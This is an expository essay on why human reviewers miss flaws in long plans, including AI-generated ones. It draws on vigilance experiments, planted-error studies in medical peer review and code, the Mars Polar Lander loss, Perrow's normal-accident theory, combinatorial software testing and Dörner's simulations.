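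Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback can track only their own answers. When they notice that they are saying "no" more often, they suspect that they have become too strict and relax their standard. Feedback lets them track their mistakes as well. If someone misjudges 10% of blue dots and 10% of the others, misses and false alarms are equally common when half of the dots are blue. When only 10% are blue, nine in ten mistakes are false alarms, so the obvious correction is to say "yes" less often.

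In a second experiment, people sorted rounded and bumpy shapes. Those who had already done the task with feedback kept their stricter standard when the feedback stopped, and did not widen the category at all.

The widening is also less dependable in realistic tasks. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked experts and novices to identify blast cells, immature blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. According to Caruso and colleagues, both groups became more reluctant to report the cells when they were rare if they received feedback, and neither group shifted significantly without it. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes a large online study of skin lesions, in which people without feedback widened the category only weakly. Fingerprint examiners also became stricter with feedback and showed no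 shift in either direction without it.

A plan reviewer who gets little feedback would probably behave like the fingerprint examiners and the blast-cell experts. If so, the rarity of flaws alone would not shift the reviewer's criterion for objecting much in either direction, though the reviewer might object to a few more borderline plans. This prediction comes from much simpler tasks, and it could fail if a briefing has told the reviewer to expect very few flaws, as Fleck and Mitroff told their volunteers to expect few tools.

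The feedback reviewers do get may also be one-sided. Staff officers are likely to complain as soon as a commander sends back a sound plan, so the commander learns about false alarms much sooner than about misses. If Lyu and colleagues are right about the mechanism, this should make the commander more reluctant to stop plans. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment that gives some support from the opposite case. Exaggerated feedback about misses made people so willing to report cancer that it reversed the usual low-prevalence effect.

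A broader definition of a flaw would do little to help reviewers find a hidden one. The students who rejected more of the ambiguous proposals could read about the deception or discomfort on the screen, but step 9 of the invented campaign doesn't mention that the radar also warns of nuclear missiles.

### Whether the laboratory describes real work

Some psychologists doubt that the vigilance decrement reveals much about human attention in general. *In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) describes it as "iatrogenic", a medical term for illness caused by treatment. On this account, vigilance declines because people are forced to monitor something, and it is misleading to call the decline the loss of a natural capacity. Hancock suggests that modern technical environments may produce other psychological phenomena in the same way.

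This criticism matters for plan review because some reviewers are freer to stop than others. An officer who has to clear a queue of AI-generated options before the end of a shift may be under enforced monitoring, but one who can put a plan down, question the staff and return to it the next morning hardly is.

Hancock's argument is compatible with vigilance declining outside the laboratory. British commanders noticed the decline among radar observers before Mackworth reproduced it, and many jobs still force people to monitor displays. Gyles and colleagues also cite declines in naturalistic tasks. It is harder to say which jobs resemble the experiments closely enough to expect the same decline.

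In *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) compared the tasks used in driver vigilance studies with the most-cited vigilance research. They listed 18 features from that research, including an isolated observer, rare signals, frequent irrelevant events and a prolonged task, and checked 69 tasks from 39 publications on driver vigilance against the list. Some tasks were part of normal driving, such as reacting to a car ahead, while others were done alongside it, such as pressing a button for a tone.

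| | Features present | Features absent | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving tasks | 36% | 18% | 46% |
| Added non-driving tasks | 64% | 23% | 13% |

Cabrall and colleagues conclude that driving tasks have little in common with the classic vigilance experiments, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. A smaller share of the features was definitely absent from the driving tasks than from the added tasks, and most of the difference in overlap comes from features that researchers did not report. Researchers stated a signal rate for only 21% of the driving tasks, compared with 80% of the added tasks. It is therefore hard to tell from these studies how much ordinary driving resembles a vigilance experiment.

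Defenders of the classic account also dispute a separate claim, the 2016 suggestion by David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek that rare false alarms have made stricter criteria look like lost sensitivity. In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, Fraulini, Gabriella Hancock (not the Hancock who wrote the 2013 critique) and colleagues reply that rare false alarms can distort estimates of the criterion as well as of sensitivity, so they are no reason to dismiss a loss of sensitivity. They also cite the large losses in See's meta-analysis, and evidence that blood flow in the brain slows during a watch, especially in tasks that burden working memory.

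The blood-flow evidence makes it harder to dismiss the decline as a statistical artefact, although blood flow might also slow because people have stopped trying. Neither this evidence nor the meta-analysis shows how often workers lose sensitivity outside the laboratory. Grier et al. defend the view that monitoring is effortful and not mindless, but that could be true of an experiment even if the experiment does not resemble a real job.

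### Seconds per item, hours per plan

The experiments differ most from plan review in how long each judgement takes. Participants in the number task had 1.5 seconds per set. The ethics proposals took longer, but the people who rated them in advance needed only about 13 seconds per proposal on average. Reviewing a plan can take minutes or hours. Participants in the number task made 480 judgements in 12 minutes, while an officer who reviews ten plans a day would need 48 working days to make as many.

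A lapse of attention has different effects when items are longer. Someone who daydreams for ten seconds during the number task loses at least six sets for good, whereas an officer reading a written plan loses a sentence or two and can go back to them if they notice the lapse. But the officer can also make mistakes that hardly arise in 1.5 seconds, such as forgetting an early step by the time a later one makes it dangerous, or deciding halfway through that the plan is fine.

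The experiments apply best to a reviewer who checks a plan one step at a time for local errors. At a minute per step, this is a monitoring task with a very slow event rate, so if Parasuraman was right, the reviewer should become more reluctant to report errors over time but no less able to detect them. The reviewer also controls the pace, which Cabrall and colleagues list among the conditions that reduce the decline. The experiments apply much less well to interaction flaws, because these don't appear at a single moment when the reviewer either responds or doesn't.

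None of these experiments measured whether people find fewer flaws in the tenth plan of the day than in the first, or fewer on page 30 of a plan than on page 3.

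## How many errors expert readers find in reasoned work

In a *planted-error study*, researchers insert known errors into a document, give it to people who check such documents, and count how many errors each reader reports. Researchers have done this with medical papers, spreadsheets and computer programs, and more recently with AI-generated plans. This task resembles plan review more than watching a stream of digits does, because readers get a long document that stays in front of them and many of the errors are mistakes of reasoning.

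### Errors planted in medical papers

The best-known studies come from the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee (1998) and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential referees. *Peer review*, by the journal's editor, Smith (1997), reports that of the 221 who replied, half found two errors or fewer, 16% found none, and nobody found more than five.

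Godlee's team tested whether referees do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a detectable difference, and the average number of errors found ranged from 1.7 to 2.1 across the groups.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a larger trial with 609 of the journal's referees. They disguised three published papers about ways of organising clinical work and inserted 14 errors in each, nine of which they classed as major. After the referees reviewed the first paper, one group attended a day of training, another received a training package by post, and a third group got neither. The second paper followed two to three months after the first, and the third about six months after that.

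Referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, as Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*. The small rise may be partly because the referees who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it. Referees most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, one of the most basic faults a clinical trial can have, but fewer than 40% of the referees who didn't recommend rejection mentioned it. The team also warned editors not to count on referees to catch errors about a study's context.

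Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors. On the second paper, the trained groups found about three major errors and the untrained group found 2.13. By the third paper, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, likewise concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve error detection.

The effect on referees' verdicts lasted longer. On the third paper, 91% of those who had received the training package recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Rejection was the right recommendation for papers this bad. But the trial included no sound papers, so it can't show whether training made referees better at telling flawed papers from sound ones or only more willing to reject.

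### Why the referees missed so much

The rarity of errors can hardly explain these results. When half of the images in Wolfe's baggage experiment contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. Every paper in Schroter's trial contained nine major errors, yet referees missed about 70% of them. Referees may have missed some because they expected better papers, since the *BMJ* doesn't usually send them such poor ones. But referees know that their job is to find fault, and Schroter's team had told them that the papers were part of a study.

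Fatigue does not explain the missed errors well either. The reviews took a little under two hours on average, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, and referees had three weeks to do them. Even if fatigue had lowered the referees' detection rate by 20 percentage points from the first page onwards, about the drop observers showed over a whole watch in tests like Mackworth's, fresh referees would still have missed about half of the errors.

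The counts may, however, understate what referees noticed. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, received the eight-error paper without knowing it was part of an experiment. In a 2015 letter, she recalled listing three fatal flaws and telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable. She offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more, but they never asked. Schroter and colleagues also acknowledge that some referees may have stopped once they had found enough to reject a paper. Smith replied to Greenhalgh that most reviewers still miss most errors, including some egregious ones.

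Referees who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, which gives some support to Smith's view. If early stopping caused most of the misses, they should have found more, because they had not found enough to condemn the paper and stop looking. Early stopping may still explain many of the misses among referees who did recommend rejection.

Stopping early does little harm when a document has nine serious flaws and any one of them would justify rejecting it. If a referee had an independent 29% chance of catching each error, the chance of catching at least one of the nine would be 95%, compared with 29% for a single catastrophic flaw. The 95% figure is too optimistic for real referees, who differ a lot from one another. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of errors found in the first paper, whereas it would be about 1.4 if referees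 were equally able and caught each error independently.

Early stopping could also be more dangerous in plan review. An officer who finds a forgotten refuelling stop sends the plan back for the staff to correct. If the officer then checks only the correction, a larger flaw elsewhere in the plan would remain undetected.

### Statements that cannot both be true

Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, used a published report on stem-cell treatment for heart failure that already contained at least 39 discrepancies, which they define as statements or results that cannot both be true. One table gave a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient accounts for 0.5%. Another listed a change of −29.3 in a measurement that had gone from 1,546 to 1,539. The report also included examinations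 of some patients after they had died or dropped out of the study.

Cole and colleagues asked 260 people in seven countries, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the report's tables and figures. Such discrepancies resemble interaction flaws, because each number can look reasonable until the reader compares it with another. Readers typically spent 20 minutes on the task and missed 95.3% of the discrepancies. Most readers (62%) found none, and 82% missed even the easiest one. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a scale with no negative values.

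The percentage understates how well these readers did, because half of them were medical students and 39 discrepancies are a lot to find in 20 minutes. The average reader found 1.8, which is not far below the *BMJ* referees' count. But more experience and time didn't help much. Among readers who had published research and spent at least the typical time on the report, the detection rate was still only 11.5%.

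Many readers apparently did not do the task as instructed. When Cole and colleagues asked what they had been doing, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the report's first two tables. Many had looked for the study's conclusions or compared the treatment groups, as people normally do when reading a trial report. If plan reviewers behave similarly, an officer told to look for dangerous combinations of steps might go back to reading the plan as a story from beginning to end.

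Cole and colleagues analysed the report at length before the study began, but their readers still found two discrepancies that the team had missed.

### Errors spread across a program

A computer program, like a plan, is a set of steps to carry out. In a 1978 experiment, Glenford Myers gave 59 experienced programmers a program of about 60 statements that contained 15 known errors. On average they found about a third of the errors, and teams who read through the code did about as well as people who tested the program on a computer.

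People find a larger share of the errors in some spreadsheets. In a 1999 experiment by Raymond Panko, students who inspected a spreadsheet alone found 63% of the planted errors, and groups of three found 83%. They may have done better than the referees because a reader can quickly check a formula by recalculating it. If three people each had an independent 63% chance of finding any given error, together they would find 95%. The groups' lower rate suggests that some errors were hard for nearly everyone to find, although group members can also persuade each other to dismiss a correct suspicion.

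In *Object-Oriented Inspection in the Face of Delocalisation* (2000), Alastair Dunsmore, Marc Roper and Murray Wood examined the defects that people in an inspection experiment had most trouble finding. Many were *delocalised*, meaning the information needed to recognise each one was spread across the program.

Suppose one part of a hospital's program records a child's weight in pounds, and another part, hundreds of lines later, treats that number as kilograms when calculating a dose. Each part makes sense by itself, but the child gets more than twice the intended dose. A reader can find the error only by remembering the first part while reading the second, or by going back to check.

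Readers often don't go back to check related parts of a work. In the 1980s, Stanley Letovsky and Elliot Soloway found that programmers who had read only part of a program tended to make plausible but wrong assumptions about the rest. Dunsmore and colleagues argued that object-oriented programming makes the problem worse because it divides a job among many small units that rely on one another, so a reader has to look up several others to understand one.

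Dunsmore and colleagues identified this pattern by looking back at defects that had already proved difficult. Planting local and delocalised defects that were otherwise alike would have given stronger evidence. Still, the explanation fits Cole's results, and the researchers took it seriously enough to test structured ways of reading code.

Steps 9, 17 and 31 of the invented campaign are similarly spread out but harder to connect. A persistent programmer can trace the child's weight through the code, or run the program with a known weight and check the dose. The officer has no such test, because the plan doesn't contain the necessary facts about the opponent.

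### Fifteen thousand pages of proof

Mathematicians have had decades to read the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Over 24 days, staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

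The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and conditions missing from the statement of a result. Axiom also counted 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages.

The largest error concerned the unbalanced group theorem, one of the results mathematicians use to show that the list of finite simple groups is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Axiom proved it another way.

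These figures show that a false assertion can survive for 40 years in work that experts read and rely on. They do not give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many errors referees and colleagues caught before publication. The experts were also right about the classification as a whole, even though part of the argument for it was wrong. An officer who approves a plan because of a faulty argument may be unable to correct the mistake, whereas mathematicians can repair a faulty proof decades later.

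Trust in an author may help such gaps persist. Axiom's software also flagged an assumption that the economist Robert Aumann had stated without proving in a 1976 theorem. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times, asked colleagues about the gap. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that they responded that the assumption made sense and that Aumann knew this. An unproved assumption can be true, but reviewers could give the same benefit of the doubt to a flawed plan from a respected staff or from software with a good record.

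### Examining, recognising and rejecting

Radiology offers a way to separate the reasons why readers miss things. In 1978 Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer. They divided the misses into three kinds:

- In *search errors*, about 30% of the misses, the radiologist never looked directly at the nodule.
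- In *recognition errors*, about 25%, the radiologist looked at it too briefly to recognise it.
- In *decision errors*, about 45%, the radiologist looked at it for a long time but did not report it.

The study was small, so the exact percentages matter less than the division. A similar one works for plans, except that the reviewer has to examine a relation and not a spot on an image. The relation may be between two steps, between a step and the opponent's likely response, or between a belief and the facts. To stop a flawed plan because of its flaw, a reviewer must examine the relevant relation, recognise the harm, and then reject the plan. The probability of doing all three is

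P(examine) × P(recognise, if examined) × P(reject, if recognised)

The following numbers for the air campaign are invented. An officer has an 80% chance of considering steps 9, 17 and 31 together. An officer who does so has a 20% chance of realising that the steps look like the start of a nuclear strike, and one who realises this has a 90% chance of stopping the plan. The officer will therefore stop the plan 14.4% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.144).

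| Invented case | Examine | Recognise | Reject | Chance of stopping the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.144 |
| Perfect attention | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Perfect attention and resolve | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Better recognition only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

Perfect attention and resolve would raise the officer's chance only to 0.2, so breaks, shorter shifts and encouragement to speak up would help little. Teaching the officer how the opponent's warning system works could help much more, since it might help them recognise the danger.

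The conclusion depends entirely on the invented numbers. With so many possible groups of three steps, the officer might have only a 5% chance of considering the right three together. If they then recognised the danger 80% of the time, their overall chance of stopping the plan would be 3.6%. Perfect attention would raise it to 72%.

The evidence from real readers doesn't show which stage is usually weakest. Many of Cole's readers seem to have failed at the first stage, since they never made the comparisons that would have exposed the discrepancies. After Cole and colleagues pointed out the discrepancies, 49% of those who gave an opinion said the paper's conclusion was wrong, while 22% still thought it was right. When a plan has a false premise, recognition is more likely to be the weak stage, because the plan's text doesn't reveal the mistake.

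### When the stages cannot be separated

The formula is useful for comparing remedies only if one stage can be improved without changing the others. Often it can't, because what reviewers know affects what they examine. An officer who knows that the opponent's radar also warns of nuclear missiles will stop at step 9 and look for other steps that could seem threatening. An officer who doesn't know this has no reason to pick those three steps out of forty. Teaching the second officer about the radar would improve both examination and recognition, so the table would understate the value of that training.

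Reviewers also differ, so it is risky to measure the stages separately and multiply the averages. Suppose half of the officers know about the radar. They always consider the three steps together, and they recognise the danger 40% of the time. The other half consider the steps together 60% of the time and never recognise the danger. The averages are 80% for examination and 20% for recognition, as in the first row of the table, and their product is 16%. But 20% of the officers complete both stages, because those who can recognise the danger are also more likely to consider the steps together. The formula gives the right answer only if recognition is measured among the officers who examined the steps together, where it is 25%.

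The last stage can also affect the first. An officer who knows that the general wants the plan approved tonight may avoid looking for reasons to stop it. Recognition and rejection are hard to separate when the officer has only a vague sense that something is wrong, because whether this unease counts as recognising a danger depends partly on how willing the officer is to act on it.

Reviewers can also stop a flawed plan for an unrelated reason, as a referee might reject a paper over one error without noticing the other eight. The formula leaves those cases out. Such a rejection may prevent a disaster, but only until the staff fixes the unrelated problem and resubmits the plan.

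An eye tracker can show whether a radiologist looked at a nodule, but not whether an officer who read steps 9 and 17 thought about them together. To test this, an experimenter could show the three steps side by side to officers who had approved the plan. Officers who then saw the danger had probably not compared the steps the first time, while those who still saw nothing wrong could not recognize the danger even with the steps together. The test would be imperfect, because picking out three steps from forty hints that something is wrong with them.

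## How steps that are each sound combine to cause harm

Suppose steps 9, 17 and 31 of a forty-step plan are dangerous in combination. An officer who approves the steps one at a time won't see the danger. The officer would see it if someone presented those three steps together, but otherwise has to pick them out of the forty.

### What two sound steps can share

Many interaction flaws arise because two steps depend on the same thing, and whoever checks a step considers only that step's use of it. Suppose a hospital plans to repair the wiring in one of its buildings. Two steps of the plan could conflict in several ways:

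- They need the same resource. One step moves intensive care onto a 100-kilowatt backup generator, another moves the operating theatres onto it, and each needs 60 kilowatts.
- They use the same signal. One step turns off the fire alarm so that dust won't trigger it, and another tells staff to evacuate when the alarm sounds.
- They need the same period of time. One step stops the lifts from two until four, and another takes a patient to a scan on a different floor at three.
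- They rest on assumptions about the same object. The pharmacists leave vaccines in a fridge because they assume its power will stay on, while the electricians cut the power because they assume the fridge is empty.

A reviewer who checks intensive care and the operating theatres separately will correctly conclude that the generator can carry each one. Running both at once overloads it by 20 kilowatts.

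A reviewer who judges each step without looking at the others would not prevent this harm by checking more carefully. Call the two generator steps A and B. Some sound plans contain A without B, and others contain B without A, so a reviewer who wants to let sound plans through has to approve both steps. That reviewer will then also approve a plan that contains A and B together. The only alternative is to reject A or B wherever it appears, which would also stop sound plans.

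### Counting the combinations

Reviewers can check combinations of steps for harm, but the number of combinations grows quickly as each one includes more steps. A 40-step plan has 780 pairs of steps (40 × 39 / 2, because each step can pair with 39 others and this counts every pair twice) and 9,880 groups of three (40 × 39 × 38 / 6).

| Steps considered together | Number of groups | Time needed at one minute per group |
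|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 minutes |
| 2 | 780 | 13 hours |
| 3 | 9,880 | 4 working weeks |
| 4 | 91,390 | 38 working weeks |
| 6 | 3,838,380 | 32 working years |

Dividing the work among specialists widens the gap. If four specialists each check every combination within their own ten steps, they will cover 180 of the 780 pairs and 480 of the 9,880 groups of three. The other 95% of the groups of three include steps assigned to different specialists. In the invented campaign, a radar expert might check step 9, a communications expert step 17 and a naval officer step 31. All three could do their jobs perfectly and still miss the danger. Even someone who checked all 780 pairs might miss it, if any two of the moves would look like a coincidence to the opponent.

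Reviewers can skip most combinations by listing what each step uses or affects and comparing only steps that share an item. If a plan has ten such items and each appears in five steps, there are at most 100 pairs and 100 groups of three to check. This would catch the overloaded generator. It would probably miss the campaign's flaw, because reviewers would list "radar" for one step, "satellite" for another and "submarines" for the third. All three steps affect the opponent's nuclear forces, but only someone who already knew this would list it.

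### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting, as planned, shortly before it entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and was never heard from again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to investigate. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) identifies the most probable cause as the descent engines shutting off 40 metres above the ground. The lander sent no data during its descent that could confirm this, and the board considered six other causes plausible.

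Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and recorded a landing after two positive readings in a row. But when the legs unfolded, high above the ground, the movement could set off the sensors. In tests, these false signals lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average, and any signal of at least 20 milliseconds would always produce two positive readings.

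| | Leg sensor | Software's stored record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | No contact | Not landed | None |
| Legs unfold at about 1,500 m | Brief false contact | Landed | None, because engine cut-off is not yet active |
| Cut-off becomes active at 40 m | No contact, so the sensor passes its health check | Still "landed" | Engines shut off |

Without its engines, the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, roughly nine times the intended speed.

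There were good reasons for both design decisions. Engineers had the software start reading the sensors early to keep the computer's workload constant, because sudden changes in load had caused trouble on other missions. They also had it ignore the readings until the lander was 40 metres above the ground, to protect against false signals. But the software stored a result from the early readings and acted on it later. JPL's board points out that an engineer who knew about the false signals might still have thought the 40-metre rule took care of them, since they would be over by then.

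The team had several chances to find the flaw. A test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal, but when engineers went through the code two weeks later, the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent and nobody mentioned the signal. The rule against using early readings was missing from the software specification, so nobody tested it. In June 1998 the team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring mistake hid the signal. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. They also tested the software with a sensor that was permanently stuck on. The software correctly ignored that sensor, which gave them some confidence in the design.

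Shortly before the landing, more than 50 experts listed ways it could fail. The list included a premature touchdown signal, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured them. The flaw was discovered only after the loss, when an engineer testing the next lander accidentally pressed the touchdown button too early. He let go, but the engines shut off anyway. Adding one line of code to clear the stored record of the touchdown signal fixed the problem.

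### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Accidents, Normal*, he traces the meltdown to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

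Perrow attributes such accidents to two properties of a system. *Interactive complexity* means that its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can immediately understand. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little slack to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow considers an occasional serious accident there "normal", meaning inescapable, even if very rare.

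The campaign would be less tightly coupled if the staff scheduled a week between steps 9 and 17. They could then watch how the opponent reacted to losing the radar and cancel the jamming if necessary. If all three steps happened within an hour, the staff would not have time to do this.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, goes further than Perrow, arguing that an accident doesn't require any component to fail. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes her principle that "safety is a system property, not a component property". An inspector can establish that a valve is reliable by examining it, but must know what it is connected to before judging whether the plant is safe. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) applies this to human decisions too. It cites an analysis of the Zeebrugge ferry accident, in which the people responsible for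 ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and operation did not know how their decisions affected one another's work.

If Leveson is right, adding a second reviewer to every step would do little to catch interaction flaws, because that reviewer would correctly approve the same steps as the first.

Mars Polar Lander is one of Leveson's examples. Dulac and colleagues say that the legs and the software performed correctly, and that the designers had failed to account for how they would interact. JPL's board says that the software was not properly implemented. Much of this disagreement is about which document the software should be judged against. The programmers' specification left out the rule against using early readings, and the software met that specification. The requirements for the lander as a whole included the rule, and the software violated it. A reviewer with both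 documents could therefore have found a fairly ordinary error. Whether a flaw looks like an interaction flaw or a local error can depend on whether the reviewer has the right rule to compare the parts with.

Fixing a flaw can also create new interactions. In 1966, a piece of zirconium came loose in the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Engineers had installed the piece as an extra safety feature. Adding one precaution to a 40-step plan creates 40 new pairs of steps and 780 new groups of three. The precaution may still be worthwhile, but a reviewer who checks only whether it solves the original problem can miss a harmful interaction with the other steps.

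### Whether the theory can be tested

Critics can fairly object that theories like Perrow's are hard to prove wrong. Perrow predicts that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable but rare, so decades without one prove little. When an accident does happen, investigators can nearly always find some interaction that contributed to it. Perrow also notes that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them, but nobody looks at the plants that had both and ran safely.

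Some researchers proposed aircraft carriers and American air traffic control as counterexamples, arguing that both are complex and tightly coupled yet have very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are neither complex nor tightly coupled. For example, air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. That description is reasonable, but if people question a system's complexity whenever it has few accidents, no counterexample can count against the theory. A fair test would have people rate many systems for complexity and coupling without knowing their accident records, then compare the ratings with those records.

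Perrow also claims less for the theory than its reputation might suggest. He writes that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters were not accidents of this kind, because all four involved large, avoidable mistakes. He considers accidents caused by the failure of a single component vastly more common. A reviewer who neglected local errors to look for subtle combinations would therefore be neglecting the more common source of accidents.

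Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic about prevention, since engineers can often simplify a design or make its parts less dependent on each other. They add that people can limit the damage from an accident without foreseeing its cause, just as a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink.

### Most software failures need few conditions

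Evidence from software is more encouraging about how many combinations matter. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, studied how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger a failure, comparing 329 error reports from a NASA data system with earlier studies of other software. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, gives the example of a failure that occurred only when an altitude setting was zero and a flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute.

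No failure in these studies required a combination of more than six conditions, and most required only one or two. Testing every pair of settings would have caught 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures. Pair tests of an automated planner for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft found over 80% of certain flaws in the planning software itself, but only about half of those in its engine and interface.

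This makes testing far more practical. A device with 20 settings and ten possible values for each has 100 billion billion combinations, but only 19,000 pairs of values. Each test sets all 20 values and so covers 190 pairs, and one tool needed only 180 tests to cover all 19,000. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, the American standards agency where Kuhn works, recommends covering combinations of four to six factors when strong assurance is needed, but warns that this can't guarantee finding every defect.

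The recorded failures may not be typical. The medical study began with 342 recalls, and 233 of the reports didn't contain enough information to count the conditions. Complicated failures may well be harder to describe, so they could be more common among those 233. Even if a fifth of the 233 needed more than two conditions, pair tests would still have caught about 85% of all 342 failures.

Mars Polar Lander's software went wrong if a touchdown signal both began and ended before the lander had descended to 40 metres. An engineer reproduced the fault by pressing one button. The team had tested a sensor that was stuck on, but hadn't thought to test one that came on briefly, and a systematic check covers only the conditions someone has listed.

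### When the combination includes an opponent

The finding should carry over fairly well to the parts of a plan that behave like machinery, such as fuel, radio frequencies, airspace and timing. Few conflicts in these parts are likely to involve more than a handful of steps, and a computer can simulate the plan to look for them. However, Kuhn and colleagues caution that their method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and plans also depend on the order of their steps. If every order of three steps could matter, the 9,880 groups of three would become 59,280 cases.

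It is less clear that reviewers could use the method to find the danger in the invented campaign. Software testing is efficient because one run tests many combinations at once, and the tester can see whether the result is wrong. NIST's *Our Research Program* notes that checking the result normally requires a known correct output for each test. A simulation can show that a bomber has run out of fuel, but nobody has a correct output for how frightened the opponent's officers will be. Without one, a reviewer has to think about each combination separately.

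The danger also depends on three facts about the opponent, one for each step, that the plan doesn't mention, so only three of the six conditions are among the forty steps. An opponent may also look for ways to make a harmless combination harmful, whereas nearly all of the software studies dealt with accidental faults.

People can also react to small things that add up. Suppose ten of the forty steps each alarm the opponent slightly, and any seven of them together would lead it to put its nuclear forces on alert. A reviewer could check every group of up to six steps and find nothing wrong. The reviewer would find the danger by checking all 18.6 million groups of seven, but could find it much sooner by keeping a running count of alarming steps, provided they could tell which steps the opponent would find alarming.

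## Why reviewers fail to foresee what a plan will cause

A plan lists only what the planners intend to do, so a reviewer has to work out what will happen as a result, including which steps an opponent will find alarming. To do this, the reviewer needs a model of the world, meaning a set of beliefs about what causes what, and has to use it to predict events from the first step onward. An officer reviewing the invented campaign has to imagine the radar going dead, the reports that reach the opponent's capital, the orders that follow, and how the attacker's own commanders will interpret those orders.

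Reviewers can wrongly predict what a plan will cause even when they know the relevant facts. Some effects arrive late or build up slowly, some feed back on their own causes, and some depend on what other people choose to do.

### Wells for a dry region

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner (1990) describes a computer-simulated development project in the Moro region of Burkina Faso. Aid workers sank deep wells to improve the lives of the semi-nomadic people there. The wells gave the people's cattle more water and better pasture, but the project ended in catastrophe. Dörner and Güss have used the simulation, called Moro, to study the mistakes people make in complex situations.

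A simpler model with invented numbers shows how a useful well can ruin a pasture. The pasture holds 500 tonnes of grass and grows another 100 tonnes a year, and each animal eats one tonne a year. Lack of water used to keep the herd at 80 animals. With the well, the herd grows by 10% a year.

| Year | Animals | Grass left at the end of the year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 520 |
| 3 | 97 | 535 |
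| 5 | 117 | 512 |
| 8 | 156 | 385 |
| 10 | 189 | 225 |
| 12 | 228 | 0 |

A reviewer who looked five years ahead would see a herd almost 50% larger and slightly more grass than at the start. In year 4, the herd first ate more grass than grew back, but the stored grass hid the shortfall. A bigger herd also has more calves, so growth leads to more growth.

Suppose the herders notice the decline after six years and stop the herd from growing. The 129 animals still eat 29 tonnes more grass each year than grows back, so the grass runs out anyway, in year 23. To save the pasture, the herders would have to shrink the herd to 100 or fewer.

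### Letting people govern

Dörner remarks that most people who write to newspapers about complex political problems think they could do much better if someone let them try. His team tested how people manage complex systems by putting them in charge of computer simulations of a developing country, a factory and a small town called Lohhausen.

Lohhausen was a simulated town with more than 2,000 variables. According to *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), a blog post about the research, 48 people each served as its mayor for ten simulated years, with control over spending and a town-owned watch factory. Many ruined the town. Unemployment soared, businesses failed and the citizens were unhappy. Other mayors did well, but intelligence test scores poorly predicted who would succeed.

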